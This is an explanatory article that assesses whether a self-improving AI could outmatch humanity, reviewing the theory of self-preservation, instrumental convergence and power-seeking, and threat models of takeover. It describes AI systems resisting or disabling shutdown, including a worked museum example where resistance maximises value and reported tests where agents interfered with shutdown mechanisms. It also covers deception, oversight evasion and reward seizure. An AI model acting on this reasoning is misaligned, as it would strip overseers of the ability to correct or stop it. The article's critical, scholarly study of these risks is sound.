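# Could a self-improving AI with broad expert knowledge outmatch humans?

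## The argument and its premises

AI safety researchers, who study how artificial intelligence might cause harm and how to prevent it, have long asked whether a machine could become too capable for humans to stop. One version of the worry concerns a general AI system, meaning one that can do most of the intellectual tasks people do. In this scenario, the system can find and fix its own mistakes, and it applies that skill to its own design. Each improved version is better at producing the next, until the result is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The system also acts to prevent its own shutdown, so nobody interrupts the process. It has expert knowledge of military strategy, the human body, energy and social science, and can put that knowledge to use. Each ability strengthens the others, and people fall further behind even with their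 own computers, armies and institutions. The conclusion is that humans could not match such a system.

No single author is known to have proposed this exact combination, but its parts appear in earlier work. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro later listed drives that he expected most goal-seeking machines to share. The research funder Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

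### Language models, training and agents

Most of the systems in this debate are built on language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, calculating at each step which piece is likely to come next. A language model relies on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by hand. Training sets these weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

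An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Developers build one by connecting a model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and other tools. For example, an agent can book the train for a trip as well as write the itinerary, while a language model by itself can only write the itinerary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

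An AI system improves itself when it raises its own abilities or efficiency, or those of a successor. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a self-improving system tends to rewrite the software around the model or help build a successor.

### The seven premises

The argument breaks down into these steps:

1. The system corrects its own errors.
2. It improves itself, and the gains compound.
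3. It acts to preserve itself.
4. It has expert knowledge of military strategy, the human body, energy and social science.
5. In each of these fields, its knowledge becomes effective action.
6. The abilities reinforce one another.
7. Humans, with their own tools and institutions, cannot keep up.

Self-correction (premise 1) includes correcting errors with or without an outside check. A bookkeeper whose total doesn't match the bank statement has such a check, and goes back through the entries until the wrong one turns up. Self-correction is harder for someone rereading a letter for tactlessness, who has no outside check and may miss the fault.

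Self-improvement (premise 2) is like a carpenter building a better workbench, which then helps the carpenter do more precise work, including on the next workbench. How far the gains compound depends on whether the improvements shrink over time. Ten successive improvements of 10% multiply performance by about 2.6. But if the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, so a system could improve itself for years and still level off.

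A delivery driver refuels because an empty van cannot deliver anything. Fuel is an instrumental goal, something one seeks because it helps to achieve another goal. Continued operation could be an instrumental goal for an AI system in the same way. Premise 3 requires only this, and does not depend on the system fearing death or having any inner life.

Premises 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. A learner driver can get full marks in the theory test and still stall the car at the first junction for lack of skill. An excellent driver with no car and no licence has the skill but lacks access. Access here means the actions a system can carry out, given its permissions, tools, money and physical reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats capability and access as separate conditions for the same reason. Expert answers to exam questions support premise 4 but provide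 almost no evidence about premise 5.

Premise 6 requires the AI's whole set of abilities to reinforce one another. Better programming would speed up self-improvement, skill with people would bring in money and permissions, and the money would pay for the computing power that further improvement needs. Human abilities can reinforce one another in a similar way. A child who reads well can learn to cook from a book, and wages from a kitchen job can buy more books.

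Then there is the human side. When burglars learn to pick a common lock, locksmiths sell a better one. According to premise 7, the better lock always arrives too late. Sienicki and Sienicki express the comparison as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster. Sienicki and Sienicki add two cautions: neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a widening gap does not by itself prove that control has failed, since the existing safeguards may still have a margin. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the slower growth of safeguards its central warning in July 2026. That supports part of premise 7, but only part. The people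 in the premise also have armies, power stations and AI systems of their own, so the comparison is between an AI and humans who use AI.

An argument can be improbable even if each of its seven premises is plausible. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the probability that all seven were true would be 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. But this calculation can understate the probability of conclusions that need only a few of the premises. For example, a system could cause a great deal of damage without ever improving itself. Sienicki and Sienicki reject a universal multiplication of risk factors partly because which factors matter depends on the route to harm and the outcome.

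### Why these four fields

Military strategy is the skill of achieving one's aims despite an opponent's resistance. A strategist chooses aims, divides limited forces, hides intentions and guesses the opponent's next move. The strategist also decides how to use the means that the other three fields supply.

Knowledge of the human body matters because humans have physical limits that software does not share. They need sleep, food and clean air, and they fall ill. An AI opponent with expert medical knowledge would understand these limits, as well as the defences against illness and how quickly they can work. The same knowledge could also lead hospitals and laboratories to give the system access.

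Water pumps, factories and armies stop without fuel or electricity, and so do the data centres in which an AI system runs. Expertise in energy would help an AI opponent secure its own supply and threaten other people's. But its dependence on energy also gives humans leverage over it, and an account of the contest is incomplete without this.

Social science covers how people form beliefs, make bargains and respond to threats. A system without a body must do much of its work in the physical world through people, by hiring, persuading or deceiving them. It would also need to predict whether governments would cooperate against it or quarrel. Of the four fields, social science would probably help the system most in acting on what it knows from the other three.

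### What counts as an opponent, and as a victory

In this argument, an "opponent" is a system whose actions people would have to overcome if it acted against them. It need not bear anyone ill will, just as a chess program doesn't. Why a system would act against people is a separate question. Its training might have given it a goal that its developers never intended, or a government or criminal group might order it to.

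Bengio and colleagues say three conditions must be met before a system escapes human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. The argument about an unmatched opponent concerns capabilities and, through premise 5, opportunity. It deals with propensity only where self-preservation is involved, which makes it narrower than most arguments in the literature. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a broader one by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Its first premise, that AI systems able to disempower humanity are feasible by 2100, is the only one about whether an AI could win. The others are that competition will lead people to build such systems, that some will be misaligned (they will pursue goals their makers did not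 intend), and that the misaligned ones will try to disempower humanity.

"Could not match" is vague, which obscures a good deal of disagreement. It can refer to at least four conclusions, each stronger than the last.

The weakest version of the claim is that the system wins a bounded contest, such as a chess match, an examination or a simulated battle, with rules, resources and a finishing point fixed in advance. Such a win may need expertise in only one field and no self-preservation.

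A stronger conclusion is that the system causes serious harm by killing or injuring people or disabling services they depend on, but society later recovers. Causing such harm is easier than winning, since a careless lorry driver can do it without outmatching anyone.

Outmatching a state is much harder. The system would have to prevail over a government that can use its police, armed forces, intelligence services and industry, change the rules during the contest, and ask its allies for help. States also differ enormously (Iceland, for example, has no standing army), so a claim that an AI could outmatch a state means little unless we know which state is meant.

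The strongest conclusion is the defeat of all humanity, meaning that all states and institutions together could not regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes, any of which would amount to defeat: the death of every human, the collapse of civilisation, and the loss of meaningful influence over the future, even if people lived comfortably. Extinction needs a separate argument, because human populations are widely scattered and some could adapt even after an enormous disaster.

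Evidence for one of these conclusions is not automatically evidence for the next. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that proving AI could badly disrupt society would not prove that the result could be a permanent catastrophe. Winning a war game is evidence that an AI could defeat a state only to the extent that the game reproduced what a state can do. How long the harm lasts matters as well as its scale. Uuk and colleagues report a classification by Charlotte Stix and co-authors that calls a severe loss of control "bounded" if people can interrupt its consequences and "strict" if the consequences are hard to interrupt. The defeat of humanity would have to involve a strict loss of control.

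### The argument in print

*Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), an article for health professionals, makes a similar argument about a machine that matches or exceeds human thinking across many fields. The machine could run at digital speed without rest and coordinate with trillions of copies of itself. Because it could learn on its own and alter its code, it would probably not stay at the human level for long. It might then resist shutdown, deceive people, and take control of energy grids and financial markets to pursue its main objective. Armitage expects that humans could not reverse its behaviour once it passed some threshold of autonomy.

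The article covers compound self-improvement, self-preservation and human inability to respond, and it also includes energy and deception. It gives less support to other parts of the argument. Armitage supposes that the machine could operate "without error" and so does not defend premise 1. Weapons and disease come up mainly as examples of misuse, in which a human adversary supplies the plan. The article also does not explain how the machine would keep control of a power grid against a determined effort to take it back, which is the subject of premises 5 and 7. It cites surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of such a machine arriving by 2047 at 50%, but these estimates don't address whether the machine would defeat humans.

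The report by Bengio and colleagues has a table of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, by which they mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The right-hand column below adds the premise closest to each capability.

| Capability | Meaning | Nearest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans with tools, in spite of obstacles | 5, and partly 1 |
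| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | 3, and 5 in social science |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | 4, in social science |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, how others can modify it, and its surroundings | 2 and 3 |
| Oversight evasion | Circumventing or disabling monitoring | 3 |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to act or to believe something | 5, in social science |
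| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself | 3, and partly 2 |

Three of the seven rows concern reading or influencing people, so social science is well covered. Military strategy, the human body and energy have no row. The lists differ because whether an AI could escape human control is a separate question from whether it could overpower people. A system might escape its overseers and still be no match for an army, and a state with perfect control of its AI might use it to crush another state. Self-improvement has no row either, although Bengio and colleagues note elsewhere that automating AI research could accelerate loss of control. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed both AI development and offensive cyber capabilities. Since the 2026 table is explicitly non-exhaustive, their absence is weak evidence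 that the experts had stopped worrying about them.

Premise 6 has the least support in this literature. Bengio and colleagues write that experts do not agree on what combination or level of capabilities would be enough for loss of control. A system would have to use several of them in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. The claim that a system needs several abilities at once is also weaker than the claim that each ability increases the others. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight similar properties, found no validated model of how the properties combine, and declined to merge their grades into one. They rated the evidence for both self-preservation and persuasion "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not estimate probability.

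These judgements also become outdated quickly. Uuk and colleagues assessed systems available up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues, who concluded that systems could not yet combine the necessary capabilities robustly, used evidence published before December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that current capabilities remain insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the International AI Safety Report for this, so it adds no new measurement of systems released in between.

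## Theoretical arguments for self-preservation

Premise 3 of the argument concerns self-preservation, which means acting to avoid shutdown, deletion or alteration. *SurvAIval* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, defines it purely by behaviour. An agent preserves itself if it blocks, delays or reverses an attempt to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, and so can keep working towards its goal. The definition leaves out the agent's own explanation, because a model's stated reasoning can differ from what drives its actions. It also leaves out the cause of the behaviour, and at least three causes are possible.

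### Built in, trained in, or derived

Designers can build self-preservation into a system. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger because an engineer programmed it to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that somebody might build self-preservation into a far more powerful system for profit, out of malice, or from a wish to see AI replace humanity.

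Training can also instil self-preservation unintentionally. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that the self-preservation seen in experiments is most likely a pattern copied from that writing. Later training may add to it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and co-authors, in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another mechanism. If the human's goal is for the agent to shut down, but the agent learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

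Finally, self-preservation can follow from another goal. An article in Scientific American describes a hypothetical robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has no built-in survival instinct, but it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

Different training data might remove self-preservation if it is a habit picked up from text. But if it follows from having a goal, it could return in any system that plans well enough, whatever text the system learned from. Most of the theory is about the second possibility.

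### Omohundro's drives

The classic statement of the argument for self-preservation is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explains the idea with a robot whose goal is to play good chess, and which takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve that goal.

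A game-playing robot would have an especially strong reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm improves every future game. Blocking its access to its code would only give it another obstacle to plan around, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden calculations.

But a bad change lasts as long as a good one, so a modification that subtly altered the robot's goal would harm its play in every future game. The robot therefore has a reason to study itself and to state its goal precisely. Omohundro expects it to state the goal as a utility function, a formula that scores how desirable each outcome is. This idea comes from economics, where an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better.

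In his talk *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro says the chess robot would also protect its goal by resisting an attempt to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. He allows three exceptions in which an agent might change its goal. The utility function might refer to its own contents, or take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. The agent might also add a taste for retaliation and show it to a rival as a deterrent.

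The simple argument for self-protection is that a chess-playing robot cannot play chess when it is turned off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while some red-faced members of lecture audiences did not.

The last drive is to acquire resources. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess well gives a robot no reason to avoid harming people while acquiring them. Omohundro concludes that a carelessly designed robot could resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal.

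The argument for self-protection is more secure than the claim that systems will turn themselves into perfectly consistent maximisers. It requires only a system that compares possible futures and can affect which one happens, while the claim about consistency requires much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later pointed out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone able to exploit them.

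### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the drives into a thesis called instrumental convergence. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (goals an agent has for their own sake) in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both theses are right, we can't assume a very intelligent machine will be kind, but we can predict something about its methods.

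Bostrom limits the claim about survival to agents whose goals extend into the future, and even they may care about their survival only "to some degree". For software, keeping the goal matters more than keeping any particular copy. If a chess program has ten identical copies, deleting one may have very little effect on the chess they play. Bostrom also thinks the word "drive" is misleading, since people file tax returns every year for instrumental reasons and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

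### A worked example

Suppose a system's only goal is to catalogue a museum's old photographs. It catalogues 100 a day and has ten days of work left. One morning, its operators announce that they will switch it off that night. If it complies, it catalogues 100 more photographs. It could instead spend the whole day trying to prevent the shutdown, with a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, it can work the remaining nine days and catalogue 900 photographs, so the expected total from resisting is 0.5 × 900 = 450.

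Resisting wins, although the goal does not mention survival. It would win at any chance of success above one in nine. But small changes to the set-up reverse the result:

| Situation | Comply | Resist | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days count | 100 | 450 | Resist |
| Only the first two days count | 100 | 50 | Comply |
| Ten days count, and trying to resist costs 400 points | 100 | 50 | Comply |
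| Ten days count, and an equally good replacement takes over after a shutdown | 1,000 | 900 | Comply |
| A hundred days count, and trying to resist costs 400 points | 100 | 4,550 | Resist |

The last row is worrying because it shows that a fixed penalty that works for a small job can fail for a large one. Designers would therefore have to know roughly how much was at stake.

Sienicki and Sienicki make the same comparison between the value of continuing and the value of stopping, and note that a replacement can make continuing pointless. They add that a system that prefers to continue can resist shutdown only if it has actions available that affect the shutdown. If the museum's system can only write captions, the operators can switch it off even if continuing has the higher value.

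### What the formal models prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the argument about resources into mathematics. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total. More resources let the agent take more actions, so they never lower the highest total it can reach.

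Now suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, such as the one where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy still extracts resources there if two conditions hold: the extraction pays for itself, and the resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them. A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Extraction is then certain if

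U > u + Δ,

where u is the best result elsewhere without the extra resources, U is the result elsewhere with them, and Δ is the most that the state of the inhabited region can matter to the agent. With u = 100, U = 130 and Δ = 20, the agent extracts. With Δ = 40, the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the proofs are not difficult and that the agent is unrealistic. The agent always finds the best strategy, which no practical system can do. It is also not part of its universe, so it has no computer that anyone could unplug, and they can represent its "death" only by adding a special rule. The model therefore supports the claim that agents seek resources much better than the claim that they seek to survive.

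*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with shutdown directly. It uses Markov decision processes, mathematical models made up of states, moves between them and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. At 0 only the next step matters, and at 1 the agent maximises its average reward over the long run.

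Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of three states: off, library or garden. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which state gets which. "Off" gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. If there were nine alternatives to "off", staying on would be optimal in 90% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that maximise average reward. They apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

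They also define power, roughly as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's current state, γ is the discount rate, V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

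In these proofs, "most" means most ways of shuffling rewards among states, but real developers choose rewards on purpose, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite models, and learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings. A chapter of Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The claim that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture in the original paper, not a theorem.

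### From self-preservation to conflict

An AI that resists shutdown is in conflict with whoever wants to switch it off. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that it would also need the means to defeat other rivals. They apply this claim to any system that has its own long-term existence as a subgoal, or whose goals are unbounded and would affect the whole Earth. They call acquiring these means militarisation, and include any instrument that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation. The possible enemies are the system's owners, nation states, other teams building AI, other AIs, and rivals that do not exist yet. A benevolent system would face the same pressure, since it would have to protect people from rival AIs.

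Turchin and Denkenberger think competition would push AI systems to seek dominance. A system with no interest in dominance would either lose to one that sought it or temporarily adopt military goals, as civilians become soldiers in wartime. One counterargument is that a superintelligence would foresee the damage from such competition and hold back. They reply that people predicted the nuclear arms race in the 1940s, but it happened anyway because no single party controlled the outcome.

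However, the argument depends largely on its opening condition, and it gives no reason to expect a system with a bounded job and no aim of lasting for ever to build weapons. Even an ambitious system might avoid building them because they would make it conspicuous, an objection Turchin and Denkenberger attribute to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Turchin and Denkenberger also consider an early revolt unlikely to succeed, since the system would have to escape its owners and rebuild itself at the same time. They think it more likely that a military project would help the AI throughout. In that case, the AI would have a state's backing rather than facing all of humanity alone.

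Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe another path to conflict. A capable system trained by reinforcement learning might seize the reward mechanism and give itself the maximum reward. It would then have a reason to preserve itself and gain power, so that nobody could stop the rewards. They cite a theoretical result that this strategy maximises reward wherever it is feasible. A bargain might prevent a fight, but they think negotiation relies on a balance of power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model implies the same, because its agent trades only while trade yields more than seizure. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue for precaution because the harm would be extreme and its probability is unknown.

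### Objections and replies

**Short-term goals.** A system that answers one question and stops has nothing to gain from existing tomorrow. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues themselves suggest short planning horizons as a safeguard. But an agent that runs a month-long project has to plan a month ahead, and agents are useful in large part because they can do long projects. Bostrom adds that a limited goal may not limit behaviour. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep recounting them to become slightly more certain that it had succeeded. But the agent would stop once the added certainty was not worth the effort of another count, which weakens his argument.

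*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects to the example of a chess robot that resists being unplugged. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside its search space, which contains moves on a board and not actions like keeping a human away from the plug. This is right about ordinary chess programs. It is less convincing for an agent that can run commands on the computer that hosts it, because its possible actions may include disabling the off switch. In tests, some agents have interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It is still unclear whether such agents have stable goals, as the argument for self-preservation assumes.

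**An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful.** In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claims that they will therefore pursue it and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together.

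The objection refutes the claim that convergence is automatic, but it leaves open how much an AI would share the scruples that restrain Thorstad. Such scruples correspond to a large Δ in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's inequality, and a large enough gain can still outweigh them. Thorstad is optimistic, partly because language models understand moral reasons. When GPT-4o was asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. But a sensible answer to a hypothetical question is only weak evidence of what an agent would do.

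**The counting argument.** Thorstad also challenges Turner and colleagues' theorem with a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. If agents would in fact go, developers could easily keep them harmless by giving them a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see counting sheep as much the same as being off, then the number of states is not a good guide to whether an agent would accept shutdown.

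This is a serious problem for reading the theorem as a forecast. It weakens Omohundro's argument much less, because that argument starts from a particular goal and does not depend on counting states. A chess robot would have reason to avoid Dreamland, however large it is, because it would not play chess there.

Thorstad also points out that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which is far short of disempowering humanity. Premise 3 requires only that an AI would avoid shutdown, so this criticism does not undermine it. But Turchin and Denkenberger's conclusion about military power requires much more than the theorem establishes.

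Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests instrumental convergence by giving agents random desires and working out what rational choice would favour. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards leaving less to chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but that disempowering humans might close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

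### The successor problem

Self-improvement and self-preservation can conflict. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, a system can improve itself by changing its code while it runs, which may crash it, or by building and testing a better copy. If the copy fails its tests, the original has to switch it off, but the copy may be more intelligent and able to resist. The original then has to find a way to pass on its goals and keep a working off switch, the same problem humans faced with the original.

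A parent AI that cared only about its goals could accept being replaced. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a weaker AI giving way to a stronger one with the same goals. But it is hard to know whether the goals are the same. Suppose the museum's system could hand over to a successor that works three times as fast. If a successor with different goals would catalogue nothing, handing over is worthwhile only if the chance of shared goals is above one in three. A system that could not check might reasonably stay as it is, and the behavior in premise 3 would then slow the process in premise 2.

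However, Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI with close rivals to take riskier routes to improvement, since a cautious one could fall behind. They also suggest that an AI building a successor might treat humans well because it expects the successor to treat it as it treated them. This is speculative, since the successor would need its own reason to follow the example.

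## Theoretical arguments about intelligence and power

An AI with a reason to resist people may still be too weak to beat them. Theorists have described two main ways it could become strong enough. Bostrom imagined a single system that becomes far more intelligent than any human. Karnofsky imagined hundreds of millions of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person working at a computer. Critics reply that power also depends on permission, money, allies and time, and that an intelligent system might be short of all of them.

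### One system far above human level

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described six "cognitive superpowers", which Karnofsky summarises in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). A system with all six could:

- do AI research, and so build a better AI
- break into software around the world
- manipulate people
- make a great deal of money quickly
- plan better than people can, and avoid any takeover attempt that they might detect and stop
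- develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build but strong enough to defeat armies

Planning and manipulation correspond to military strategy and social science, two of the four fields in the argument. Bostrom's account leaves out the other two, the human body and energy, although a system could study both as part of its research. A system that began with only the ability to do AI research could use it to acquire the other five abilities. So in his account, premise 6 (the abilities reinforce one another) follows largely from premise 2 (the system improves itself).

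Bostrom calls the outcome a decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, quote the definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". They treat having this advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps, since an AI could be able to dominate the world but never use that ability to cause harm.

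The size of the advantage needed depends on the opponent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about a race between states to build superintelligence, argues that to gain a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to undermine that power's threat of nuclear retaliation. Winning every conventional battle would not be enough if the loser could still destroy the winner's cities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that had only today's AI, but fail against one whose AI was only slightly less advanced. A rival might also steal the technology, or resort to sabotage or missile strikes before it fell too far behind.

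Whether "slightly behind" is close enough depends on the speed of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2026 estimate that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Bostrom's route therefore relies heavily on an intelligence explosion, or at least on a leader that nobody can copy or catch up with.

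### Human-level AIs in very large numbers

Karnofsky supposes in a post that around 2036 somebody builds a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the hardware used to train it could then run an enormous number of copies.

In a footnote's calculation, training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. The copies would number more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

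Both inputs come from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but Karnofsky adjusted them to describe an early arrival. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and that training uses ten times the computing Cotra expected to be available in 2036. Karnofsky says that the report's central assumptions would produce even more copies, at a later date. The estimate is only as reliable as the ratio between the two inputs. If a copy needed ten times as much computing to run, there would be about 30 million copies. If training took only 10^27 operations and each copy needed the same computing to run, there would be about 300,000.

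The post also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs cooperate to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky responds to the objection that people could unplug the servers by suggesting that the AIs could find human allies to rent property and computers for them, and might appear to work normally until they were secure. This is speculative and doesn't explain how the AIs would maintain their electricity supply and hardware. Another objection is that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would balance one another. Karnofsky answers that if the AIs are all on the same side, only the total numbers and resources on each side matter. But 300 million AIs working loyally for rival owners would not be a united opponent, so the assumption of cooperation is at least as important to the argument as the arithmetic.

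Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate from the computing power one leading developer has today. They argue that it could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level in AI research at running costs like today's. Their supplementary material divides 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text) by 500,000 tokens for one researcher's daily work, which gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands. The weak point is the assumption that 500,000 tokens can replace a day of research, which holds only if their quality matches a top researcher's work. A larger workforce also brings diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues note that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work or struggle to divide up the most valuable projects.

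*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) offers a rough comparison. It estimates how many digital minds computers could run at any one moment, with intermediate scenarios ranging from about 60,000 to 400 million in 2030 and from 3 million to 20 billion in 2050. It assumes that such minds get only 0.01% or 0.1% of computing power, and it counts something different from Karnofsky's human-level workers. In each year, the highest figure is more than 6,000 times the lowest, which is a good reason not to rely on any single headcount.

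The number of AI instances people can run could grow so much that today's number becomes irrelevant. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 times for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 times for spending on hardware, and 3 times for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. If this growth continued for ten years, people could run 10 billion instances for every one they can run now, which is more than the human population. Genewein and colleagues add that more capable models might each need much more computing, which would reduce the number.

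### Advantages of being software

An AI also has advantages over a person that have little to do with how clever it is. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow as computers improve:

- It can take in and produce information very quickly. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- More computing power lets it think faster, or pursue more lines of thought at once.
- Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can memorise large parts of the internet.
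- It can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running.
- People or the AI itself can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. They can also pause it or restore it from a backup.
- Many copies can share what they learn. If the copies are alike, they can even exchange the adjustments that learning makes to their weights.

Copying would probably matter most in a conflict. An army needs decades to replace an experienced commander, while an AI could be restored from a backup. A developer could also train one AI medical specialist and run a million copies, whereas human societies have to teach each doctor separately. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems built on the same model can make the same errors, so an opponent that found a weakness in one copy might have found it in all of them.

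Genewein and colleagues mention other drawbacks of digital systems. Analogue computation, which doesn't use ones and zeros, could in principle use less energy. A digital system must also convert signals whenever it senses or acts on the physical world. An agent can't always learn to make good decisions from a recording of another agent's decisions, which limits the value of shared experience. Genewein and colleagues also cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, general ideas because they communicate so slowly, and that machines with fast connections may not need them. Machines seem to pick up some of these ideas from training on human writing, but it's unclear whether this is enough. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

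### Culture, tools and headroom

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk [existential risk] case*, rejects the claim that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, which people often use to argue that a more intelligent machine would dominate humans in the same way. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated over thousands of years, and from banks, markets and the internet, which help large numbers of people work together.

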